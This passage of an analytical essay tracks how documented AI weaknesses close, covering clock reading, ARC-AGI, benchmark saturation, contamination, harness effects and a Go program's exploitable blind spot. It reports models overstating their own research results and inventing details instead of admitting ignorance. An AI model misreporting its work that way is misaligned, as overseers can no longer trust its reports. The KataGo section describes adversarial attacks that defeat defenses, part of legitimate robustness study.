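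**Letter counting** became a famous weakness in 2024, when people noticed that chatbots often found only two r's in "strawberry". Models read text in fragments, not letters, so the spelling is partly hidden from them. OpenAI's o1, released that September, could get around this by spelling the word out before counting. That fixed the "strawberry" example within months, but success on one word is weak evidence about letter counting in general.

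**Calendar questions** were part of the same Edinburgh study as the clocks. Models answered questions about dates using a picture of a full year's calendar. OpenAI's o1 got 80% right, and the next-best model got 47%. On the clocks, o1 got only 5%. Reasoning in text apparently helped a lot once the model had read the dates, but it couldn't make up for misreading a dial. The calendar gap has probably narrowed, since models have become much better at reasoning, but this is a guess because calendars have no running leaderboard like ClockBench's.

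**Altered versions of the surgeon riddle** have circulated since about 2023. They too lack a running score, partly because an altered riddle stops being a good test once it is famous. Researchers have measured the same kind of failure in planning. Stanford HAI reports that GPT-5 solved 205 of 360 problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order or moving packages between places, one more than LAMA, a conventional planning program. When researchers scrambled the words in the problem descriptions and left the logic unchanged, LAMA still solved 204, but GPT-5 solved only 152. In 2025 a leading model still depended on familiar wording for about a quarter of its successes. That figure may be much lower for the models of late 2026.

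### The record so far

The times in the table run from when a weakness was first documented to when the best model caught up with the average person. For open or uncertain weaknesses, they run to December 2026. The image-generation entry is Scott Alexander's bet with his reader Vitor about compositionality.

| Weakness | First documented | Score then | Human baseline | Latest score | Time elapsed | Status |
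|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | about 2011 | 58% (2016) | about 92% | about 90% (2019) | about 8 years | Closed, or nearly |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (2020) | 64% | 98.5% (Nov 2026) | about 5 years | Closed Dec 2024 |
| Marcus's GPT-2 and GPT-3 examples | 2020 | Chosen failures | None | No running score | about 2 years | Mostly closed by 2022 |
| Relations between objects in generated images | June 2022 | Frequent failures | None | Passed the bet's prompts (2025) | about 3 years | Closed on the bet's terms |
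| Altered surgeon riddle | about 2023 | Single examples | None | No running score | about 3 years | Uncertain |
| Letter counting | about mid-2024 | Single examples | None | No running score | a few months | Famous example closed |
| Reading clocks | Feb 2025 | 22.6%; 13.3% on ClockBench (Sept 2025) | 90.7% | 66.7% (Sept 2026) | 22 months | Open, narrowing |
| Calendar questions | Feb 2025 | 80% | None | No running score | 22 months | Uncertain |
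| *Pokémon Red*, Claude models | Feb 2025 | Stalled near third gym | Finish in about 25 hours | Finished (May 2026) | 15 months | Closed, with tools |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 4% | 60% | 95.8% (Nov 2026) | under 11 months | Closed by Feb 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.26% | about 48% (estimate) | 100% (Nov 2026) | 5 months | Closed Sept 2026 |
| Reading moving gauges | April 2026 | Unreliable | None | No later result | 8 months | Open when last tested |
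| Drawing three clocks at requested times | Oct 2026 | 34% | None | 34% | 2 months | Open |

### How weaknesses get onto the list

The table is not a fair sample of everything AI does badly, so it may be wrong to conclude from it that a named weakness lasts a year or two and that the newest ones last only months.

Most of these weaknesses became known because they are funny, easy to explain and easy to score. The same qualities make them easy to fix. Illingworth argues that the clock gap narrowed once somebody turned it into a benchmark. He contrasts this with a plan Claude once proposed to him for an online community, which Claude called low-maintenance without considering how tired he would be later in the week. Nobody records how much a fortnight's work tired them, so there is no data to train on and no score to improve. Such weaknesses are seldom listed, and if they are fixed more slowly,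 the table makes progress look faster than it is.

Clocks offer a rough check on this, because reading a dial, following a moving needle and drawing a dial are related skills that have had very different amounts of attention. The skill that has had the most attention has improved most, as we would expect if attention mattered more than a general improvement in handling dials. This is only a hint, because the three tests use different scales and image generators are often separate systems from the models that read clocks.

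New benchmarks can make progress look faster than it is, because people build them from tasks that current models fail, which makes the first scores low by design. Suppose two models each fail 10% of easy tasks, but only half of their failures overlap. On a benchmark built entirely from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second will score 50%. If the second model comes out later, this will look like rapid improvement, even though the models are equally good. The effect was probably small for ARC-AGI-3, and the later rise real. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came from different companies but both scored below 1%, so their failures overlapped almost completely.

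Any list of closed weaknesses will show the recent ones closing fastest, even if nothing has sped up, because a weakness documented in March 2026 can count as closed in December only if it closed within nine months. Averaging only the closed rows would also understate how long weaknesses last, since it would leave out weaknesses that are still open, such as clock reading, which has lasted 22 months so far.

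The ARC-AGI series largely avoids this problem, because each version would be in the table whether or not models had passed it. Models took about five years to reach the average person's score on the first version, less than eleven months on the second and a little over five months on the third. Three tests are a small sample, and companies were already competing on the first when the second and third came out. But the times differ so much that progress on this kind of puzzle probably did speed up.

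### The pattern that remains

Six of the weaknesses in the table have a record of repeated attempts: Winograd schemas, clock reading, *Pokémon Red* and the three versions of ARC-AGI. Models improved a great deal on all six, and they matched or nearly matched people on all except clock reading. Because of the selection problem, we can apply this finding only to weaknesses that someone can measure and that developers have a reason to fix.

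Progress on these weaknesses was also abrupt. Language models gained five points on ARC-AGI-1 in four years and then about 70 points in a few months. Claude Opus 4.6 was stuck in Victory Road for months, and the next model got through. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score went from 8% to nearly 100% in eight weeks. A long period without progress was therefore poor evidence that a measured weakness would last.

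The table can't be used to estimate how long weaknesses last if they don't have scores tracked over time. For example, the surgeon riddle has been well known for years, but it is still unclear how often the best models fail a version they have not seen.

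## Whether passing a test means the weakness is gone

Optimists and skeptics disagree about whether a weakness is gone once the best model matches the average person on a test. Amodei can count each passed test as another barrier gone, but Marcus thinks a model can pass a test and still have the weakness it was meant to detect.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the top score, 38.3%, compared with 25.3% for GPT-5. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) argues that such gains don't bring models closer to human intelligence. It says models had only improved at the kinds of questions in the exam, which had become "a target to optimise against". That may be true, but the scores alone can't show it, because a model that had improved at everything would also have scored higher.

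### Four ways a score can rise

If the model has improved in general, its scores should also rise on tests its developers could not have prepared for, and on related skills.

The developers may instead have trained the model on material that resembles the test, without using the real questions. The model then improves much more on the test than on closely related tasks, just as training on artificial clock pictures did not help models read photographs of real clocks. Another sign is that a model uses a test's conventions before anyone has explained them, as Gemini 3 did when it applied ARC-AGI's color code to grids of plain numbers.

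Contamination means the model has seen the test questions in training. Researchers can detect this by testing the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, written after its training ended. A model that has memorized answers will do much worse on the new questions. This method is less effective at exposing targeted training, because a model that has practiced on similar questions may also do well on the new ones.

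Finally, someone may have improved the harness. This is the easiest cause to check, since it only requires running the same model in both harnesses, or the old model in the new one. People often skip that second run, as they did when Claude finished *Pokémon Red*.

Several of these causes usually act at once, so it helps to measure how much of a gain carries over to new questions. Suppose an old model scores 50% on a public test and a new one scores 90%, but on fresh questions of equal difficulty they score 48% and 70%. The gain is 40 points on the public test and 22 on the fresh questions, so 18 points of it didn't carry over.

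OpenAI's two versions of ExploitBench, its test of attacks on known software flaws, allow a rough comparison of this kind. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose 21.5 points on the old version and 33.5 points on the version built from recent flaws. The improvement was therefore real, and the old version understated it because Astra had reached the maximum score of 100%.

Keeping a test private makes contamination less likely but doesn't rule it out. An outsider who tests a commercial model usually has to send the questions to the company's computers, because the company won't hand over the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's pilot of a technical fix, which uses cryptographically secure environments to make benchmark results for proprietary models easier to trust. Even if the questions stayed completely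 secret, companies could still train on similar ones.

### Rewriting the questions

Another check is to change a question's wording but keep its logic. For the scrambled planning problems that Stanford HAI describes, the control was LAMA, a conventional planning program that uses only the logic. LAMA did as well as before, so the scrambling had not made the logic harder. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems than before, which measures how much it depended on familiar words. People may depend on them too, since it is easier to plan with blocks and packages than with meaningless names, so a fair comparison with people would test them on the scrambled problems as well.

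GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and there is only weak evidence on whether newer models' scores drop less. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 7% of its old score on recent flaws, while Astra kept 39%. This suggests the drop is shrinking. However, these are only two models from one company, the questions were new rather than rewritten, and there was no control like LAMA to show how much harder the new questions were.

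If models keep improving, the drop in scores on rewritten questions has to shrink eventually, because a model that answers every version correctly shows no drop. Less encouragingly, it can also shrink because companies can train on the rewritten questions once researchers publish them. The altered surgeon riddle has been around for about three years, so a model that answers a well-known altered version correctly may have seen it before.

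### Why tests stop separating models

A test can also stop being informative when the best models all get similar scores. To study how often this happens, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, collected 190 benchmarks from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only tests that had clear scoring and usable leaderboards and that, generally, at least five reports had used. They then added others to fill gaps. The final set had 60 benchmarks, aged from one month to more than nine years.

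They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level that seems reachable on the test. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near that level, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their definition doesn't use human scores.

To measure saturation, they compare the best score, *s*₁, with the fifth-best, *s*₅, on a test with *n* questions. They divide the difference by an estimate of the noise in it:

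*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √{[*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / √*n*}

The saturation index is exp(−*R*²). It is close to 1 when the gap between the models is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. On a test with 400 questions where the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 85%, *R* is about 0.48 and the index is about 0.79. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

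By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. But that count depends heavily on how the formula estimates noise. Akhtar and colleagues divided by √*n*, rather than the usual *n*, so that a few enormous benchmarks would not dominate the results. With the usual estimate, the index in the example falls from 0.79 to 0.01. Their own check found that switching to the usual estimate barely affects the ranking of the benchmarks, but only 18% of them stay in the same one of five bands. So the study is good evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but weaker evidence that about half are highly saturated.

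The index also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. A benchmark looks just as saturated when five models are bunched at 30% as when they are bunched at 95%, so a high index doesn't mean that models have mastered the task.

Akhtar and colleagues tested six ideas about what makes a benchmark saturate:

| Hypothesis | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, but only 4 of the 60 were private |
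| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw figures, but the English-only tests were 16 months older on average |
| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic or mixed ones | Partly supported: tests curated by experts were less saturated at similar ages |
| Multiple-choice and similar tests saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference |
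| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | Some support for age, none for use once they allowed for age |
| Tests built from templates saturate faster | No significant difference |

Even age had only a modest effect. A surprisingly high 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend with age was not statistically significant.

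Akhtar and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy alone, since companies can still learn what a private test is like. That is sensible, but four private tests are too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. They also recommend larger tests, which they found were less saturated. This is partly because their formula gives a larger test a lower saturation index even when the scores are identical. Larger tests do separate models better, but the finding doesn't show that the skills they measure take longer to learn.

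The study gives ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-made test that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Ten models have since tied for first place on ARC-AGI-1, so good design only delayed saturation there.

Saturation can mean that models have mastered a task or that the test can no longer measure differences between models. Faulty questions make it harder to tell which. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or overlap with training data. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected correct solutions. Scores on a test like that may plateau mainly because of flaws in the test.

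### One model, two scores

When GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games without instructions, at six levels of reasoning effort in two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Plain harness | Richer harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
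| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Every run used the same network, but only the richer harness preserved Astra's reasoning between requests. In the plain harness, Astra had to rely on its notes.

More reasoning effort did not make up for the lost memory. As Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Astra with no reasoning effort in the richer harness beat Astra at maximum effort in the plain one by 34 points. Effort made a large difference in the plain harness and almost none in the richer one. A likely explanation is that the model had to repeatedly work out the game from its notes in the plain harness, and extra reasoning helped it recover what it had lost. The costs fit this explanation. The plain harness was more expensive at every effort level, at roughly $26,000 to $50,000 for a full run, compared with $17,000 to $23,000 in the richer one. On the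 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the richer one.

Constantin's title still goes too far. She notes that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra used the richer harness and Sol the plain one. Astra scored 62.7% in the plain harness, so the change of harness can't explain 55 points of the rise. The other 37 points came with that change. By this count, the better model contributed more to the rise than the richer harness did, though the split might look different if someone had first moved Sol to the richer harness.

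The 62.7% figure is fairer for comparing Astra with another company's model, and it also shows how well Astra manages when it must decide for itself what to remember. But 99.9% is probably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, even though they had no scratch pad.

So a user with the richer harness can treat this weakness as gone, though a critic can still say that the model handles its own notes badly. ARC Prize does not claim that either score shows Astra is AGI.

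### Humanity's First Exam

Even without contamination or a special harness, an average score can hide unreliable performance. A model that gets 97% of easy questions right might fail the same 3% every time, or it might occasionally fail any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, was designed to measure how dependable models are on questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

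Kelly and colleagues started from popular social media posts about models failing elementary tasks and expanded them into a trial set of 500 prompts. They then sorted the skills involved into 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions for each. A question had to be simple to explain and solvable without expertise, and a leading model's failure on it had to seem absurd.

In May and June 2026 they also gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept a question only if at least one answer was wrong. 321 questions met all the conditions.

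The final exam has 136 families of four prompts, or 544 in all, covering 20 of the abilities. Each family has an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that 79 families combine text with images and 57 use only text. Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private.

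Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, without web search or the ability to run code. Their scoring builds on pass@k (at least one of *k* attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all of them do). If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ.

A model that passes a test with probability *p* = 0.97 on each independent attempt has a 99.9999% chance of passing at least once in four attempts (pass@4), but only an 88.5% chance of passing all four (pass^4).

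The exam's main measure, family pass^4, is stricter still. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came fifth, with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 73.7%.

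If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get all 16 answers in a family right about 61% of the time. (The 88.5% calculated above was for four attempts.) The top models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must cluster in certain families. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 0.48 errors per family of 16 answers. All of those errors fall in the 14.2% of families that it fails, so each failed family has about 3.4 wrong answers on average. A failed family therefore usually contains more than one wrong answer, but the model still gets most of its answers right.

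The top five models also scored 100% on family pass@4, a lenient measure that allows failed attempts. So they could solve every family, but not reliably. This supports Marcus's complaint about robustness more than it supports the claim that models lack some ability altogether. The differences between models are more encouraging for optimists, because better models are much more dependable, even on questions that weaker models can sometimes answer. The weakest model did almost as well as the best on the lenient measure but passed only 18.6% of families on the strict one.

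The strict measure, family pass^4, also separates models that single-attempt scores do not. For the top five models, Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives a saturation index of about 0.9 for single attempts and about 0.5 for family pass^4. A stricter scoring rule can make a test that looks nearly saturated informative again.

The exam also includes rewritten variations of its questions. The top models averaged 97% over all the prompts, so they got at least 96% on the variations, even if they answered every original question correctly. Rewriting the questions therefore lowered their scores by at most about four percentage points. GPT-5's score fell far more on the scrambled planning problems, but the two results are not very comparable. The exam's original questions were new, so unlike with a famous riddle, a model had no familiar version to rely on.

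The questions were chosen because a model had answered them wrong, so the results don't mean that the best models are unreliable on one easy task in seven. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe a similar filter for Humanity's Last Exam, which rejected questions that models could already answer. The filter for the First Exam was looser. Even if all five models had a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, there was a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one error in 20 attempts. Some questions probably got in because of a real weak spot and others because of bad luck. Only one of the five models came from OpenAI, so if models from the same company tend to share weak spots, the choice of models may also have made the exam slightly easier for OpenAI's later ones.

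Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher, so by the ordinary definition of a capability gap, they have no gap on this exam, at least on single attempts. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 21% of families. People's errors surely cluster, so the true figure is probably higher, but it may not be close to 100%. To show that the best models are less dependable than people, researchers would have to give people all four questions in each family four times.

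Visual perception accounts for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. More reasoning helped much less with these errors than with those involving text and symbols.

Google DeepMind is also running a public contest until December 15, offering $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise to people who find everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If the organizers publish how many entries the models answered correctly, we will learn how hard it now is for people to find an easy question that the best models fail, which hardly anyone has measured.

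## Weaknesses that have resisted longest

Optimists and skeptics also disagree about whether some weaknesses differ in kind from those already overcome. For example, researchers have worked for years on one simple blind spot in a Go program that plays far better than any person.

### The ring that beats a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and a search to look ahead. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 64 visits, KataGo already plays better than any human.

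Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the blind spot by training a second program to attack KataGo. The attacker repeatedly played frozen copies of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. When it planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early versions that searched very little and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

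Wang and colleagues' first attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. They added a rule against early passing and trained a new attacker. It set up a group of stones for KataGo to surround, and the stones KataGo placed around the group joined into a ring. The attacker then closed in on the ring, which KataGo did not defend until it was too late. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

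The attacker otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs. People can copy its strategy because it is easy to describe and KataGo makes the same kind of mistake whenever a suitable ring forms. Wang and colleagues report that human experts used the strategy to consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

### Three attempts to fix it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses and trained a new attacker against each defended program.

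**Training on examples.** In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings in them. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but new attackers kept beating it with variations of the attack. One of them also used an unrelated trick that gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. The developer added examples of the newer attacks in February 2024. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, with KataGo using 65,536 visits.

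Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against an attacker, then retrained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's practice games were against the latest attacker. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the final KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096.

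KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and this might explain why it misjudged large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program played at the level of top professionals, but an adapted attacker beat it in 78% of games.

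| Version attacked | KataGo-style search (visits) | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on examples, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Trained on more examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 56% result shows that a year and a half of patching had not solved the problem. The two results came from different attackers, so the rise from 27% isn't evidence that extra examples made KataGo worse.

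A KataGo developer suggested a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study. Rings can differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways, so KataGo has a vast number of situations to learn. When it plays itself, it often encounters ordinary fights between groups but rarely encounters rings, and what it learns from the fights doesn't carry over well. Bhatia's puzzle model failed similarly on boards that were almost solved. Many flaws therefore remain in KataGo, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

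Ju, Wu and colleagues have since made some progress. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they alternated convolutional and transformer layers in a network trained on human games. On 24 games by the original attacker, this cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is more encouraging than a patch because the improvement came from the network's design rather than from practice against the attack. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, which is the test that the earlier defenses failed.

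KataGo moved to transformer networks in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. That makes KataGo stronger, but earlier versions also got stronger while they had this weakness.

### What Go tells us about language models

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It plays Go far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and in every training game its opponent was trying to win. The attack is therefore strong evidence that a system with excellent average performance can still have a simple weakness that someone can find with modest resources.

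The KataGo result is weaker evidence about language models. KataGo learned Go by playing itself and cannot read a warning. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against the ring, and a language model can at least take in the same advice. The attackers could also practice on a frozen copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas a company that sells access to a language model can watch for probing and change the model in response. But people can send a language model almost any text or picture, so there are far more possible attacks to defend against.

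The Go result is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will run into a failure. KataGo's weakness hardly matters to someone who wants a game analyzed, though it would matter a great deal if money depended on the result and the opponent had learned the attack from the paper.

Some weaknesses do differ in kind from clock reading or Pokémon in one respect, because an attacker chooses the next position after seeing how the last defense worked. Developers can close a gap like clock reading by making the model right nearly all the time, but to close one that an attacker can exploit, they have to remove every flaw the attacker has the resources to find.

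### Inferring what a picture does not show

Researchers can find gaps in how models understand pictures without training an attacker. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and short videos. The answers are not directly visible, but most adults can infer them at a glance. One question asks whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another asks why someone has stopped running after a bus. People got 93.1% right, and the best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Scale Labs' leaderboard now has Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead at 55.4%, but both scores have a margin of error of about four points.

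The selection of questions probably raised people's scores somewhat. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only those with an answer they all agreed on. People would score lower on a test that included ambiguous scenes. But reviewers mostly dropped questions because they were ambiguous or could be answered just by looking closely, not because a model had answered them correctly, so the process did not force models to score low.

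Guo and colleagues conclude that current ways of scaling up AI have so far brought limited progress on this skill. Their own results suggest faster progress than that:

| Series of models | Scores of successive versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT Sol (5.6, 6, 6.1) | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus (4.8, 5, 5.5) | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| Google Gemini Flash (3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8) | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |
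| Meta Muse Spark (1.2, 1.3) | 24.5%, 37.4% |

All of these models faced the same newly written questions, so the rise probably didn't come from practice on the test. Progress was uneven, and some versions barely improved on earlier ones. But the gap between models and people shrank from 63 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, to 40 with Astra, from September. The gap is still large, but it is shrinking so quickly that it doesn't look fundamental.

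Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. In 53%, the model misjudged something visible, such as size or the direction someone was facing. In 41%, it failed to infer something hidden, such as a motive or an earlier event. Only 5% came from faulty logic. Kelly and colleagues also found that perception caused most of the remaining errors on Humanity's First Exam.

More reasoning helped unevenly. When Astra's reasoning effort went up one setting, its accuracy fell by 14 points on questions that required working out what had happened before a scene. The categories average only about 47 questions, so some of that drop may be chance.

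Tools helped much more. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it could crop, enlarge and re-examine the pictures. That was close to Astra's score without tools, though Claude typically took 72 steps to do what a person does at a glance. With tools, Astra scored 59.3%.

Errors about depth barely decreased. Models often assume that two things that overlap in a flat picture are the same distance from the camera. Across the four combinations of model and tools, these errors fell only from 102 to 101, while total failures fell from 944 to 759. Enlarging a picture doesn't add the missing depth information, so the model has to infer depth from knowledge of how the world is laid out. This part of the weakness comes closest to fitting LeCun's complaint that models don't understand the physical world.

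### Guessing when ignorant

Guo and colleagues also gave Astra the questions without the pictures. It got 6.6% right. Most of these were questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented details to support it.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it did not know. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*). A few weeks earlier it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*).

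These percentages measure wrong answers as a share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. A model that refused every question would therefore score a perfect 0%. If two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives 295 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% gives 20.

The usual way of scoring tests encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should guess even when it is 99% sure that it is wrong. If a wrong answer instead costs *c* points and the model's chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from guessing is

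*p* − *c*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays only above 50% confidence. With a penalty of nine, it pays only above 90%.

A model has to estimate its own chance of being right and decline to answer when that chance is too low. Researchers could separate these two skills by telling a model the penalty for a wrong answer and checking whether it answers fewer questions as the penalty rises.

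People are an imperfect standard here too. In the study by Guo and colleagues, people said they were unsure on 63 of the 522 questions and got 85.7% of those right, compared with 94.1% of the others. From these figures, I calculate that they had felt sure of about 27 of their 36 wrong answers.

The large differences between companies are the best evidence about whether this weakness will last. Four figures from two months are too few to show a trend, but Argon's 4% shows that a leading model can mostly avoid bluffing. Some of the difference probably comes from how much each company wants its model to attempt hard questions, since a cautious model also declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

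Agents face a similar problem when a user's instructions are incomplete. HiL-Bench, another test on the Scale Labs site, measures whether an agent notices missing information and asks a useful question about it. Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%. Here too, a model near the top on many other tests is well behind, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 65.3%.

### Research judgment

In research, a bad guess can waste weeks before anyone notices. The research group Epoch AI tried to measure judgment directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they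 already knew of the human method. The trend is hard to measure because this kind of test no longer works once models have read about the method they are supposed to discover.

For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November, Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of employees. No model fully met that standard on any task. Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 about 82%, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general ability. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking them to check themselves would not have helped much.

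OpenAI's figures look much better. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, also from November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The figures cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers chose to hand over, so they understate progress if researchers hand over harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers learn to avoid tasks that agents fail.

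OpenAI and Epoch are also measuring different things. At OpenAI, a researcher decides that a task is worth doing before an agent starts on it. Epoch's October test had the model choose what to try, and its November test measured whether the finished work was good enough to use. Agents are clearly getting better at carrying out research tasks, but there is much less evidence that they are getting better at choosing which ones to do.

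Reading evidence is a narrower part of judgment and is easier to score. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on 161 questions about scientific images, and a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly on all three attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 64%, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. One task was to estimate the weight of a protein from a faint spot on a gel. Astra enlarged the image once and answered correctly. Grok 4.7 looked at the image 20 times and drew grids and reference lines, but still gave the wrong range, apparently because it measured from the printed label instead of the spot.

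### Learning on the job

Patel once thought that the inability to learn from experience on the job would hold AI back longest, and this weakness is also the hardest to quantify. An employee who has been corrected a hundred times usually needs fewer corrections. But a company normally stops adjusting a model's parameters before releasing it, so the model doesn't change as people use it. A harness can save notes, but a new session without them starts from the same place as the last one.

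ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing this. But ARC Prize deliberately made its 135 games different from one another, so the test rewards learning quickly within a game rather than improving over many games.

Astra's results in the two harnesses offer a hint about lasting learning. In the plain harness, it had only its notes to remember earlier work. It did much worse there than in the richer harness, but still far better than models from a few months earlier. That is progress at taking notes on a short game with fixed rules. It is unclear whether it extends to keeping track of a client's changing preferences over six months.

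Researchers could run a better test by giving a model a hundred related tasks from a real job, with feedback after each, and giving the same tasks to a copy whose memory they erase after every task. If the first model succeeded on 60% of the last twenty tasks and the copy on 55%, experience would have added only five percentage points. Researchers could compare that gain with a new employee's, and repeat the test a month later to see how much the model and the employee had each retained. They would also need to check that learning one client's habits had not made the model worse at serving others.

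A novice Go player who hears about the ring attack once can start defending against it, but the Go program KataGo trained on examples for more than a year and still lost to new versions of the attack.

### What the slow cases share

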